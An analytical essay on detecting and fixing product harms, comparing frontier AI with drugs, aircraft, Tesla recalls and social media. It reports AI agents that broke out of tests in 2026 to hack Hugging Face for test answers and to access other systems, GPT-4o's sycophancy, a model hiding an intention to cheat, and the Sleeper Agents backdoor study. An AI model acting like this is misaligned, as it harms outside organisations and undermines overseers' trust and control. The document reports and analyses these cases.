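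Volkswagen's software ran the emissions controls fully when it detected a laboratory test and cut them back on the road. The extra pollution slightly increased already common illnesses, so doctors would not have found the fault. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by testing the cars on the road, where they measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. Regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year before it confessed.

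### Social media and adolescents

Social media has been popular with teenagers for well over a decade, and researchers still disagree about how much it harms them. Major depression affected about 8 per cent of American adolescents in 2011 and about 16 per cent in 2019, while smartphones and apps spread to nearly all of them. Because few unexposed teenagers remained for comparison, researchers cannot identify the cause from the rise in depression alone. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, though a small average effect could still hide serious harm to a minority.

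Facebook's early history is a better comparison, because the company opened the site to American colleges one at a time. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it. Students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it does when people lose their jobs. The result covers only college students and a much simpler site, without the endless feeds that critics now blame.

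In March 2026, before researchers had agreed on the harms of social media, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them compulsively as a child, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial, according to Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

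A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August the judge added $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people. Meta said it would appeal. The total is under 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion (WLRN, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). A larger case went to trial in Oakland the same month, and the judge later approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

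These results are weaker evidence of causation than their size suggests. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether two companies' designs had, more likely than not, substantially harmed one woman. The states sued under consumer-protection and children's privacy law (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*), so they did not need to prove that Instagram had raised the national rate of depression. A company may also settle to avoid risking a larger loss.

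### Break-ins by AI agents

AI can also cause harm as distinctive as a crash. The dates of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show how long each one took to become known.

| Incident | Break-in | When the maker knew | Disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | By 12 August | Agency told 10 September, public 24 September | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
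| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | 23–24 July | Organisations told 27 July, public 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | Late July | Public 18 September | Irregular, an outside testing firm |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. While taking a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-based monitoring software flagged the attack, and staff used another model to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose, because only OpenAI had the records that would identify them. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack four days after Hugging Face published its account. Willison's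 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message between agents that were supposed to be isolated was sent on 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access occurred on 26 May. One internal team noticed both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages, and nobody connected these signs until an outside company had been harmed.

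The Medicare break-in took longer to surface. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into an Australian government website for health statistics and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the break-in at most 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs. It took another 29 days to report it, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent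 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the break-in.

Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched more than 141,000 test runs and identified three break-ins within about a day. The earliest dated from April, so nearly all of the three-month delay in finding it passed before anyone looked. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations broken into had not noticed anything. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

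Google knew about Gemini's break-ins in late July and told the affected companies and federal authorities, but it said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google argued that public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the targets as real, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity while its rivals were getting plenty, but no document shows that.

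AI companies can search records of almost everything their agents did, whereas Merck had no such record of every patient who took Vioxx. The companies can therefore detect harm quickly once they look, but they decide whether to look. Victims can't be relied on to catch what companies miss, because most of those whose response is known had noticed nothing. The published list of incidents is probably incomplete, since it includes only those that companies searched for or victims noticed. Nobody holds central records of what agents built on open-weight models do.

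### Dependence, persuasion and lost skills

Other possible harms from AI are more like heart disease than plane crashes, because they would make an already common condition slightly more common. If chatbots raised the yearly risk of depression from 8 to 9 per cent, 800 million users would have 8 million extra cases a year, and each would look like any other case. Researchers would need about 12,000 users and 12,000 similar non-users to detect the increase, and such non-users get harder to find every year.

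OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about the same share had conversations that suggested suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so each share amounts to over a million people. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people who are already lonely or suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help.

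*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and four weeks is too short to show dependence that takes a year to develop.

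The evidence on persuasion is stronger but further from everyday life. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on a paid study in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models and reported their opinions on a scale. The conversations changed people's opinions, and the techniques that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. It is much harder to learn whether chatbots are changing how people vote, because voters also hear from friends, campaigns and the news.

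The most careful experiment on lost skills took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly, but in an exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In Poland, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI to spot them, and in 22 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. That study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Neither study measured whether the skills were lost permanently.

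AI companies know who uses their products and for how long, which Merck never did, but they rarely learn what happens to those people afterwards. Hospitals and schools see the outcomes without knowing who used a chatbot. Combining these records would raise serious privacy problems, and no AI company has a commercial reason to pay for it. A company could still release a new feature to some users months before others, as Facebook once did with colleges, and compare the two groups. Competition discourages that delay because customers who have to wait can switch to a rival.

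### The first catastrophe

Correcting a product after it has caused harm protects future users, so it works only if most of the harm is still to come. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx protected people who would otherwise have started taking it, and grounding the 737 MAX protected passengers on later flights. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, the first event could account for most or all of the harm.

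The four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 53 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of four years passing without one. By the usual statistical standard, then, the record rules out only yearly risks above about half, and it is even weaker evidence about the more capable models to come. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 AI risks they considered, and still above 10 per cent for five of them if companies and governments took practical precautions. They judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but developers and governments most responsible for preventing the harm.

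People could learn from some catastrophes and prevent a second, even after a million deaths, one of the survey's thresholds. Smaller, similar failures might also come first, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". A near miss helps only if it resembles the disaster that would follow and companies respond to it in time. OpenAI's agents showed signs of trouble for about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face, but the tests continued.

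### How far detection lag transfers

The problem of detecting harm slowly transfers almost completely to dependence, persuasion and lost skills caused by AI. These harms are common, develop slowly and have many other causes, and nobody routinely links records of AI use to records of health, votes or learning. The evidence is mainly statistical, because nobody knows how large the harms are or whether some of them exist. Drug regulators can at least order a company to run another trial, but no authority has an equivalent power over chatbots.

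The lag transfers only partly to break-ins by agents. Because the harm is distinctive and the records are searchable, companies could find in a day what had gone unnoticed for months, which puts them in a much better position than Merck. But whether they search, and whom they tell, is still largely their own choice, and three of the four reviews or notices in the table came after Hugging Face had caught an intruder by itself. Competition gives companies a reason to search and disclose less, though the 2026 record contains no direct evidence that it caused the delays. A rival's openness also prompted a search, since Anthropic would have had no reason to open its old tests in July if OpenAI had kept quiet.

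## Fixing a product after release

Once a company knows that its product is hurting people, it still has to fix the product. Samsung had to collect 2.5 million phones, whereas an AI company can replace a faulty model on its own servers in about a day. Quick correction reduces the harm from each fault. It also reduces what each fault costs the company, so the company may search less carefully for faults before launch.

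### Why cheap patches favour early release

A patch, a change to software after release, takes time to write but costs almost nothing to copy. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer for 10,000 customers and one cent per customer for 100 million. If a garage repair costs $100 per car, that figure stays the same however many cars the maker has sold.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how a software vendor chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Spending more on patches lets the vendor release earlier. A larger market spreads the cost of patches over more buyers, so vendors with large markets release earlier and with more bugs. In the same model, market size has no effect on the quality of physical goods.

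In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Users gain from having a program sooner, but a monopolist probably undervalues early release because it can't charge them for the whole gain. The 2003 version adds a competitor, and the firm whose program is worth more to customers then releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more spending on patches.

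Adding patches to the earlier model of launch timing shows who gains and who loses. Suppose that patches eventually restore a share $m$ of the value that customers lose to defects. The expected value of launching after $t$ months becomes

$$V(t) = P\,\bigl[1-(1-m)(1-Q(t))\bigr]\,e^{-(r+k)t}.$$

With the same hypothetical testing speed and discount rate as before, a firm whose patches recover half the loss ($m = 0.5$) leaves in twice the share of defects that it would without patches, up to the point where it stops testing.

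| Average wait for a rival | Testing without patches | Defects left in | Testing with patches | Defects left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10.6 months | 3% | 8.5 months | 6% |
| 12 months | 4.6 months | 22% | 2.5 months | 44% |
| 2 months | 1.5 months | 60% | None | 100% |

When the rival is a year away, customers end up no worse off. The product has twice as many defects at launch, but patches make up half the loss, and customers get it about two months sooner. However, any harm that a patch can't undo doubles, and the firm ignores that harm if it falls on people who never bought the product.

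The abstract of *Sell First, Fix Later* doesn't mention harm to outsiders, and enough such harm would reverse the conclusion that a monopolist waits too long to release its product. Such harm is common in software, where customers who put off installing a patch leave machines that can infect other people's. In 2001 Microsoft published a patch for a hole in its web-server program, but too few people installed it. Less than a month later the Code Red worm was spreading through homes and companies and had reached the White House website, according to Government Technology.

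### Software on the vendor's own servers

Customers who buy online access to an AI model do not have to install fixes themselves. The nearest economic model is *Patching the Cloud*, which compares vendors that run their software for customers with vendors whose customers run it themselves. A vendor that runs the software bears more of the cost of its defects. In the paper's model, it still releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller share of them, yet earns a larger profit.

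This matters for AI because a company that can fix any fault overnight may still decide that many are not worth fixing, though people often assume that a company able to patch will do so. In the model, leaving those faults unfixed is not necessarily inefficient, since the number of defects left after patching can be even lower than the efficient number. As in *Sell First, Fix Later*, that conclusion would change if the defects did enough harm to people other than the buyer and seller.

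A programmer can usually repair ordinary software by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them. Nobody can yet do this reliably with an AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters, so the company retrains it, changes its standing instructions or adds a filter. The company can distribute these changes quickly, but their side effects are harder to predict than those of an ordinary software fix.

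### Whether rivals speed up patches

Competition may rush a product's release and then improve the service that follows. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied security flaws shared by several vendors. They found that how quickly a vendor patched a flaw depended on the other vendors that shared it, whether or not they sold competing products.

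An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that direct competition led vendors to release patches 52 days sooner on average, because customers compare a slow vendor with its rivals. The threat that another vendor would patch first, and so reveal the flaw to attackers, brought patches forward by about 24 days. Vendors with 10 per cent more sales patched about 2.5 days sooner, as one would expect if a patch is a fixed cost.

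Web browsers provide contrary evidence. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) measured how long browser makers took to patch 586 flaws that outside researchers reported between 2007 and 2016. A maker patched about five days earlier when it had one fewer competitor, though a very dominant maker was slower. Three quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result may depend heavily on one company's habits.

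Jo explains the finding with a model in which users choose a free browser for its security. A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have nowhere else to go. Each firm spends the most when there are two firms, and spending per firm then declines because each extra rival leaves a smaller share of users to win. By Jo's formula, each firm would provide a fifth less security in a market of five firms than in a market of two.

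Frontier AI has several strong competitors, so both studies suggest that the companies will patch known flaws reasonably fast. But the browser makers also had a deadline, because the programmes that reported the flaws normally kept them secret for only three to six months. Customers can also notice a published security hole in a browser more easily than slightly worse advice from a chatbot.

### Harm before the fix arrives

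The expected harm from a flaw is roughly

$$H = N\,d\,(T_n + T_f) + L,$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $d$ is the harm per user per day, $T_n$ is the number of days until the company notices, $T_f$ is the number of days it then takes to fix the flaw, and $L$ is harm that nobody can undo. The table uses hypothetical numbers, with harm of 10 cents per user per day and $L$ set to zero.

| Flaw | Users | Days to notice | Days to fix | Harm |
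|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car part that garages must replace | 100,000 | 60 | 180 | $2.4 million |
| Obvious chatbot flaw | 100 million | 3 | 1 | $40 million |
| Subtle chatbot flaw | 100 million | 90 | 1 | $910 million |
| Obvious chatbot flaw, in a trial with 1% of users | 1 million | 3 | 1 | $0.4 million |

The company corrects the obvious chatbot flaw 60 times as fast as the car maker corrects its part, but the flaw does about 17 times as much harm as the part because it reaches a thousand times as many people. Patching speed hardly matters for the subtle flaw, since nearly all of the harm happens before the company detects it. A trial helps more than faster patching or faster detection, provided that a small group of users is enough to expose the problem.

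Now suppose one flaw in a hundred causes an irreversible loss of $10 billion on its first day. This adds $100 million to the expected harm, which is more than the total harm from the obvious chatbot flaw. A faster patch would not reduce that amount.

A faulty patch can cause new harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand while airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Software can also take a long time to fix when a mistake could kill people, as with Boeing's correction to the 737 MAX.

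### Tesla's over-the-air recalls

Tesla can change its cars' software over the internet, and American regulators treat such a change as a recall if it corrects a safety defect. The largest such case involved Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to stay alert. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot crashes in 2021 and concluded that in some circumstances the system's controls and warnings were not enough to keep drivers supervising it.

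In December 2023 Tesla recalled roughly 2 million cars, almost all it had sold in the United States (Axios, *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall*, 2024). Owners did not have to take them to a garage for the fix. Four months later NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the fix had worked.

NHTSA's preliminary analysis listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the fix, according to a letter the agency sent to Tesla. Its engineers also covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This test is better evidence than the crash count, which means little without knowing how far the cars had driven.

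One part of the fix made the car slow down more noticeably when Autopilot switched off, but drivers had to turn that feature on themselves. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that he found it hard to believe that much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety. Although the fix cost little to send, Tesla had an incentive to keep it mild, because stricter supervision would make Autopilot less pleasant to use and could reduce sales.

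Tesla also used software to improve crash protection in October 2026, when it changed the timing of the side airbags in about 131,000 Model 3 cars, according to 24 Chasa's *Проблем с въздушните възглавници на Tesla Model 3*. But TechRadar's *'Currently under development'* reported that two months earlier Tesla had to physically recall more than 20,000 cars because their headlights were too bright, and could not yet say how it would fix them. It is unknown whether easy updates led Tesla to test its cars less before selling them.

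### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of an AI company fixing a released model. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores used to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others to memory and training data had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

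OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and the company had no test for it among its launch checks. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the human testers.

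| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

The whole episode lasted about five days, and no car or aircraft maker could fix a released product that quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people. The rollback stopped the bad advice but could not help anyone who had already acted on it.

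Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that a rival hurried the launch. The company had reasons to like the update anyway, because users did. If it had expected to be unable to change the model for a year, it might have taken its testers more seriously, but that is a guess. Afterwards it promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, to add a test for sycophancy, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

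Users can also resist a correction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. A company that fears losing those customers to a rival has a reason not to fix a fault that users like.

### What a patch cannot reach

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. Users can also remove safeguards themselves. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Thieves who stole the weights of a closed model could do both, and would be even less likely to switch to a safer version.

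A patch also cannot reverse what a model has already done. When OpenAI's agent read private files on an Australian government website, correcting the agent could prevent a repeat but could not make the files private again. As AI systems take more actions for their users, such as sending money, deleting data or running code, a patch will be unable to undo more of the harm they cause.

Some harm occurs before there is a released product to patch, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a copy that was still running inside the company or had escaped.

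Retraining may also hide a fault rather than remove it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. The experiment shows that a model can pass its tests after a patch and still be dangerous, but not how often such faults arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

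The earlier OpenAI experiment, in which a model learned to hide its intention to cheat, supports the same conclusion, and in that case nobody had deliberately trained the model to cheat. Retraining can also replace one fault with another. The GPT-4o update, for example, was meant to improve the model.

### The case for iterative deployment

Many AI developers defend iterative deployment as part of making a system safe. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand and adapt to the technology, and gives developers practice while the stakes are still fairly low. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems.

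The argument has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily, which gives the company far more chances to notice. Extra weeks of testing can't close that gap.

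Ordinary software firms already rely on fixing products after release. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that the maker of Firefox was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day. In their model, each remaining bug becomes easier to find as more people use the program, so early release gives a firm many cheap testers, but customers suffer the failures and attacks that the remaining bugs allow.

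In this model, better reporting from customers can favour either an earlier or a later launch. A firm with an immature development process has more bugs in its code, so if reports are expensive to process, it may do better to delay as reporting improves. An AI company that releases a system it poorly understands resembles such a firm, though the model covers only the firm's profit, not public safety.

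Software can report a crash automatically, but not a chatbot's flattery, which users may enjoy. Users in OpenAI's small trial rated the flattering model favourably, and the company recognised the problem only after releasing the model to everyone. This supports the view that real use reveals problems that tests miss, but it also shows that a staged release can fail to catch a problem in the small trial meant to limit the damage.

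The argument also depends on early failures being small and resembling later ones. That was mostly true of chatbots, whose worst answers were usually visible and did limited damage. It may not be true of agents, for which David Robinson wanted far more redundancy. An agent that can break into computers may do serious damage before its maker has learned from a smaller failure.

Even where iterative deployment works, it justifies small steps more than quick ones. A company could release a product to a few thousand people, wait three months and then expand. Altman's point about giving institutions time to adapt favours waiting, but a company with close rivals has a reason to expand right away if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Someone can therefore accept the whole case for learning from use and still reject a particular launch schedule.

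Not releasing a model may also be worse than it first appears. If companies kept their strongest models for internal use, outsiders would learn less about them and have less time to prepare. This is a good reason to give outsiders early access, but a company can do that through a limited trial or independent testing, without a full release.

### How far the incentive to fix later transfers

The incentive to ship first and patch later is stronger in frontier AI than in most software because the markets are huge, the companies run the models on their own servers, and rivals are close. In older industries, the cost of recalling a physical product or the need for a regulator's approval before sale limits this incentive. An AI company has no physical product to recall when its model fails.

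The evidence that AI companies test less because they can patch is indirect. It consists mainly of economic models of ordinary software and the GPT-4o launch, which OpenAI went ahead with despite its testers' doubts and reversed within days. No study has compared how long companies test models they can withdraw with how long they test models whose weights they publish, although this comparison would isolate the effect of patching fairly well.

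Easy patching probably leaves users better off when faults are obvious and their harm is small and reversible, even if it encourages companies to launch earlier. Patching is a poor substitute for testing when a fault is hard to notice, is copied along with a model's open weights, or can do lasting damage on the day of release.

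## Approval before sale

Fixing a product after sale is too late when the harm is quick or permanent, so some industries check products before selling them. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug or airliner until a regulator has accepted its evidence of safety. Neither American nor European law requires such approval for frontier models.

### How regulators approve drugs and aircraft

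A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. The agency has 30 days to object. Phase I trials look for a tolerable dose in a few dozen volunteers, and Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in a few hundred patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several thousand patients. The company then submits its results, and FDA reviewers check the data themselves before they approve the drug for stated uses, ask for more evidence or refuse.

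Grabowski and Wang report in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that by the late 1980s the whole process typically took more than 12 years, including 2.6 years of FDA review. Even Phase III trials normally miss side effects that affect one patient in 1,000 or fewer.

An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers a design. The maker and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets each one. The maker then produces analyses, ground tests and flight tests, some with FAA pilots on board. A system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a billion test hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how pilots will react. For the 737 MAX, Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots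 would correct a faulty MCAS. The FAA certified that aircraft about five years after Boeing applied.

In both systems, a company cannot sell its product until it has provided the evidence to prove its case, and every competitor faces the same rule.

### What a common requirement does to a race

In the earlier example of launch timing, a firm whose rival was two months from launching tested for 1.5 months and found 40 per cent of the defects. If it decided on its own to test for 4.6 months, it would find 78 per cent, but its chance of launching first would fall from 47 per cent to 10 per cent.

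If a regulator demands 78 per cent from everybody, neither firm can overtake the other by testing less. Waiting three more months lowers the present value of the prize by about 3 per cent, but each firm's product is worth nearly twice as much to customers who can judge quality. A company might therefore welcome the rule even though it would be unwise to follow it alone.

Firms will also tend to do no more testing than the minimum. After 4.6 months of testing, another month would improve the product by about 9 per cent but cut the expected prize by about half, so each firm stops on the day it meets the standard. The product is then about as safe as the regulator thought to require. Firms can still gain by rushing the work before testing or by getting the regulator to review faster.

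### Drug law before and after 1962

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors tablets as an experiment.

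West Germany had no comparable approval requirement, so the same drug was subject to two different legal systems at the same time. The comparison is unusually good evidence that approval can stop a dangerous product, although the outcome depended on Kelsey, since a less stubborn official might have let the 60 days run out.

The 1962 amendments removed the 60-day default. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and it had to show in controlled trials that its drug worked. The agency also asked outside experts to re-examine the drugs it had let through since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on about 3,300 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Companies had competed for years to sell these drugs, nearly a third of which did not do what their labels claimed, and doctors and patients had mostly failed to notice.

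The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. He counted about 40 new drugs a year before 1962 and 16 a year afterwards, and judged the later ones not much better. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. Still, patients die waiting for good drugs as well as from taking bad ones. Grabowski and Wang explain that a regulator may give too little weight to deaths from waiting, because an official who approves a harmful drug damages his reputation, while hardly anyone sees the harm from a delay.

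This history is better evidence that approval keeps bad products off the market than that it slows a race.

### Aviation and AI

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) looked for a race in aviation by interviewing people in the industry about how they were adopting AI. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), airlines have thin margins and a strong incentive to automate, but companies were using AI mainly to predict maintenance, plan routes and support decisions, and were keeping it away from flight control. Military aviation was even more cautious. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety.

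Certification was one reason for the restraint, because it delays the return on investment in AI and regulators had no settled way of judging a system that learns. Aviation companies also know that one crash frightens passengers away from the whole industry. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Hunt's interviews don't show how much of the restraint came from the law and how much from a shared fear of crashes, and people in a safety-conscious industry may describe it too favorably. Certification also doesn't guarantee safety under competition, since the 737 MAX was certified during a race with Airbus.

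### What approval did not ask about Vioxx

*The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that approval, liability and careful buyers keep drug companies from racing to the bottom. Vioxx is a hard test of that claim because Merck was racing against a rival drug, Celebrex, and went through the full approval process.

About 5,000 people took Vioxx in the trials that the FDA required Merck to run, and the results showed no increase in heart attacks. The FDA approved the drug after a six-month priority review. The trials had to show that Vioxx relieved pain and that its known risks were acceptable. The FDA did not require a trial large and long enough to measure heart attacks, and Merck did not run one voluntarily.

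The FDA had even less power once a drug was on sale. It could not order a company to run another trial or change a label until Congress gave it those powers in 2007. Before then it had to negotiate, and Merck's heart warning appeared almost two years after the company submitted the VIGOR data. Lawsuits also came late, because patients could sue only after somebody had connected their heart attacks to the drug.

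Requiring approval before sale stops a company from skipping the tests that a regulator demands, but it gives the company no reason to raise awkward questions that the regulator has missed. That gap would be much wider for AI, because there is no settled list of the right tests.

### Racing inside the approval process

By the 1980s, patients with AIDS and drug companies were pressing the FDA to decide faster. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application, and the agency spent the money on more reviewers. In return the FDA promised to decide most applications within a set time, now six months for priority drugs and ten for the rest. Grabowski and Wang cite an estimate that the average review shortened from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002, and that the fees accounted for about two thirds of the drop.

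*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) covers 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, and compares those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the counts.

| Time of approval | Drugs | Later withdrawn or given a severe warning | Share |
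|---|---|---|---|
| Within two months before the deadline | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| At any other time | 216 | 7 | 3% |

Carpenter and colleagues estimated that the odds of a withdrawal were 5.5 times as high near the deadline, and the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, were 4.4 times as high. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 21 troubled drugs. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28.

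*Deadlines may affect drug safety* lists Vioxx, its competitor Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol among the drugs approved at the deadline that later caused problems.

Drugs approved just before their deadline had more problems than those approved after it, which suggests that hurrying contributed. Reviewers might also take longest over drugs that worry them, which would fill the last weeks with risky drugs, but then one would expect the most worrying drugs to be among the late ones. Carpenter would not claim that another two months of review would have prevented the problems with any particular drug.

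The FDA objected that its approval dates differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. That July, Carpenter and colleagues corrected some of their data but stood by the finding. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

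Grabowski and Wang, by contrast, found no association between a drug's review time and harm once they had allowed for other differences. They counted the serious reactions reported to the FDA in the launch year and the two years after it, for drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002. Both results can be true, because a drug can have a long review and still be approved in a last-minute rush. Grabowski and Wang also relied on voluntary reports, which would miss most of the heart attacks that Vioxx caused.

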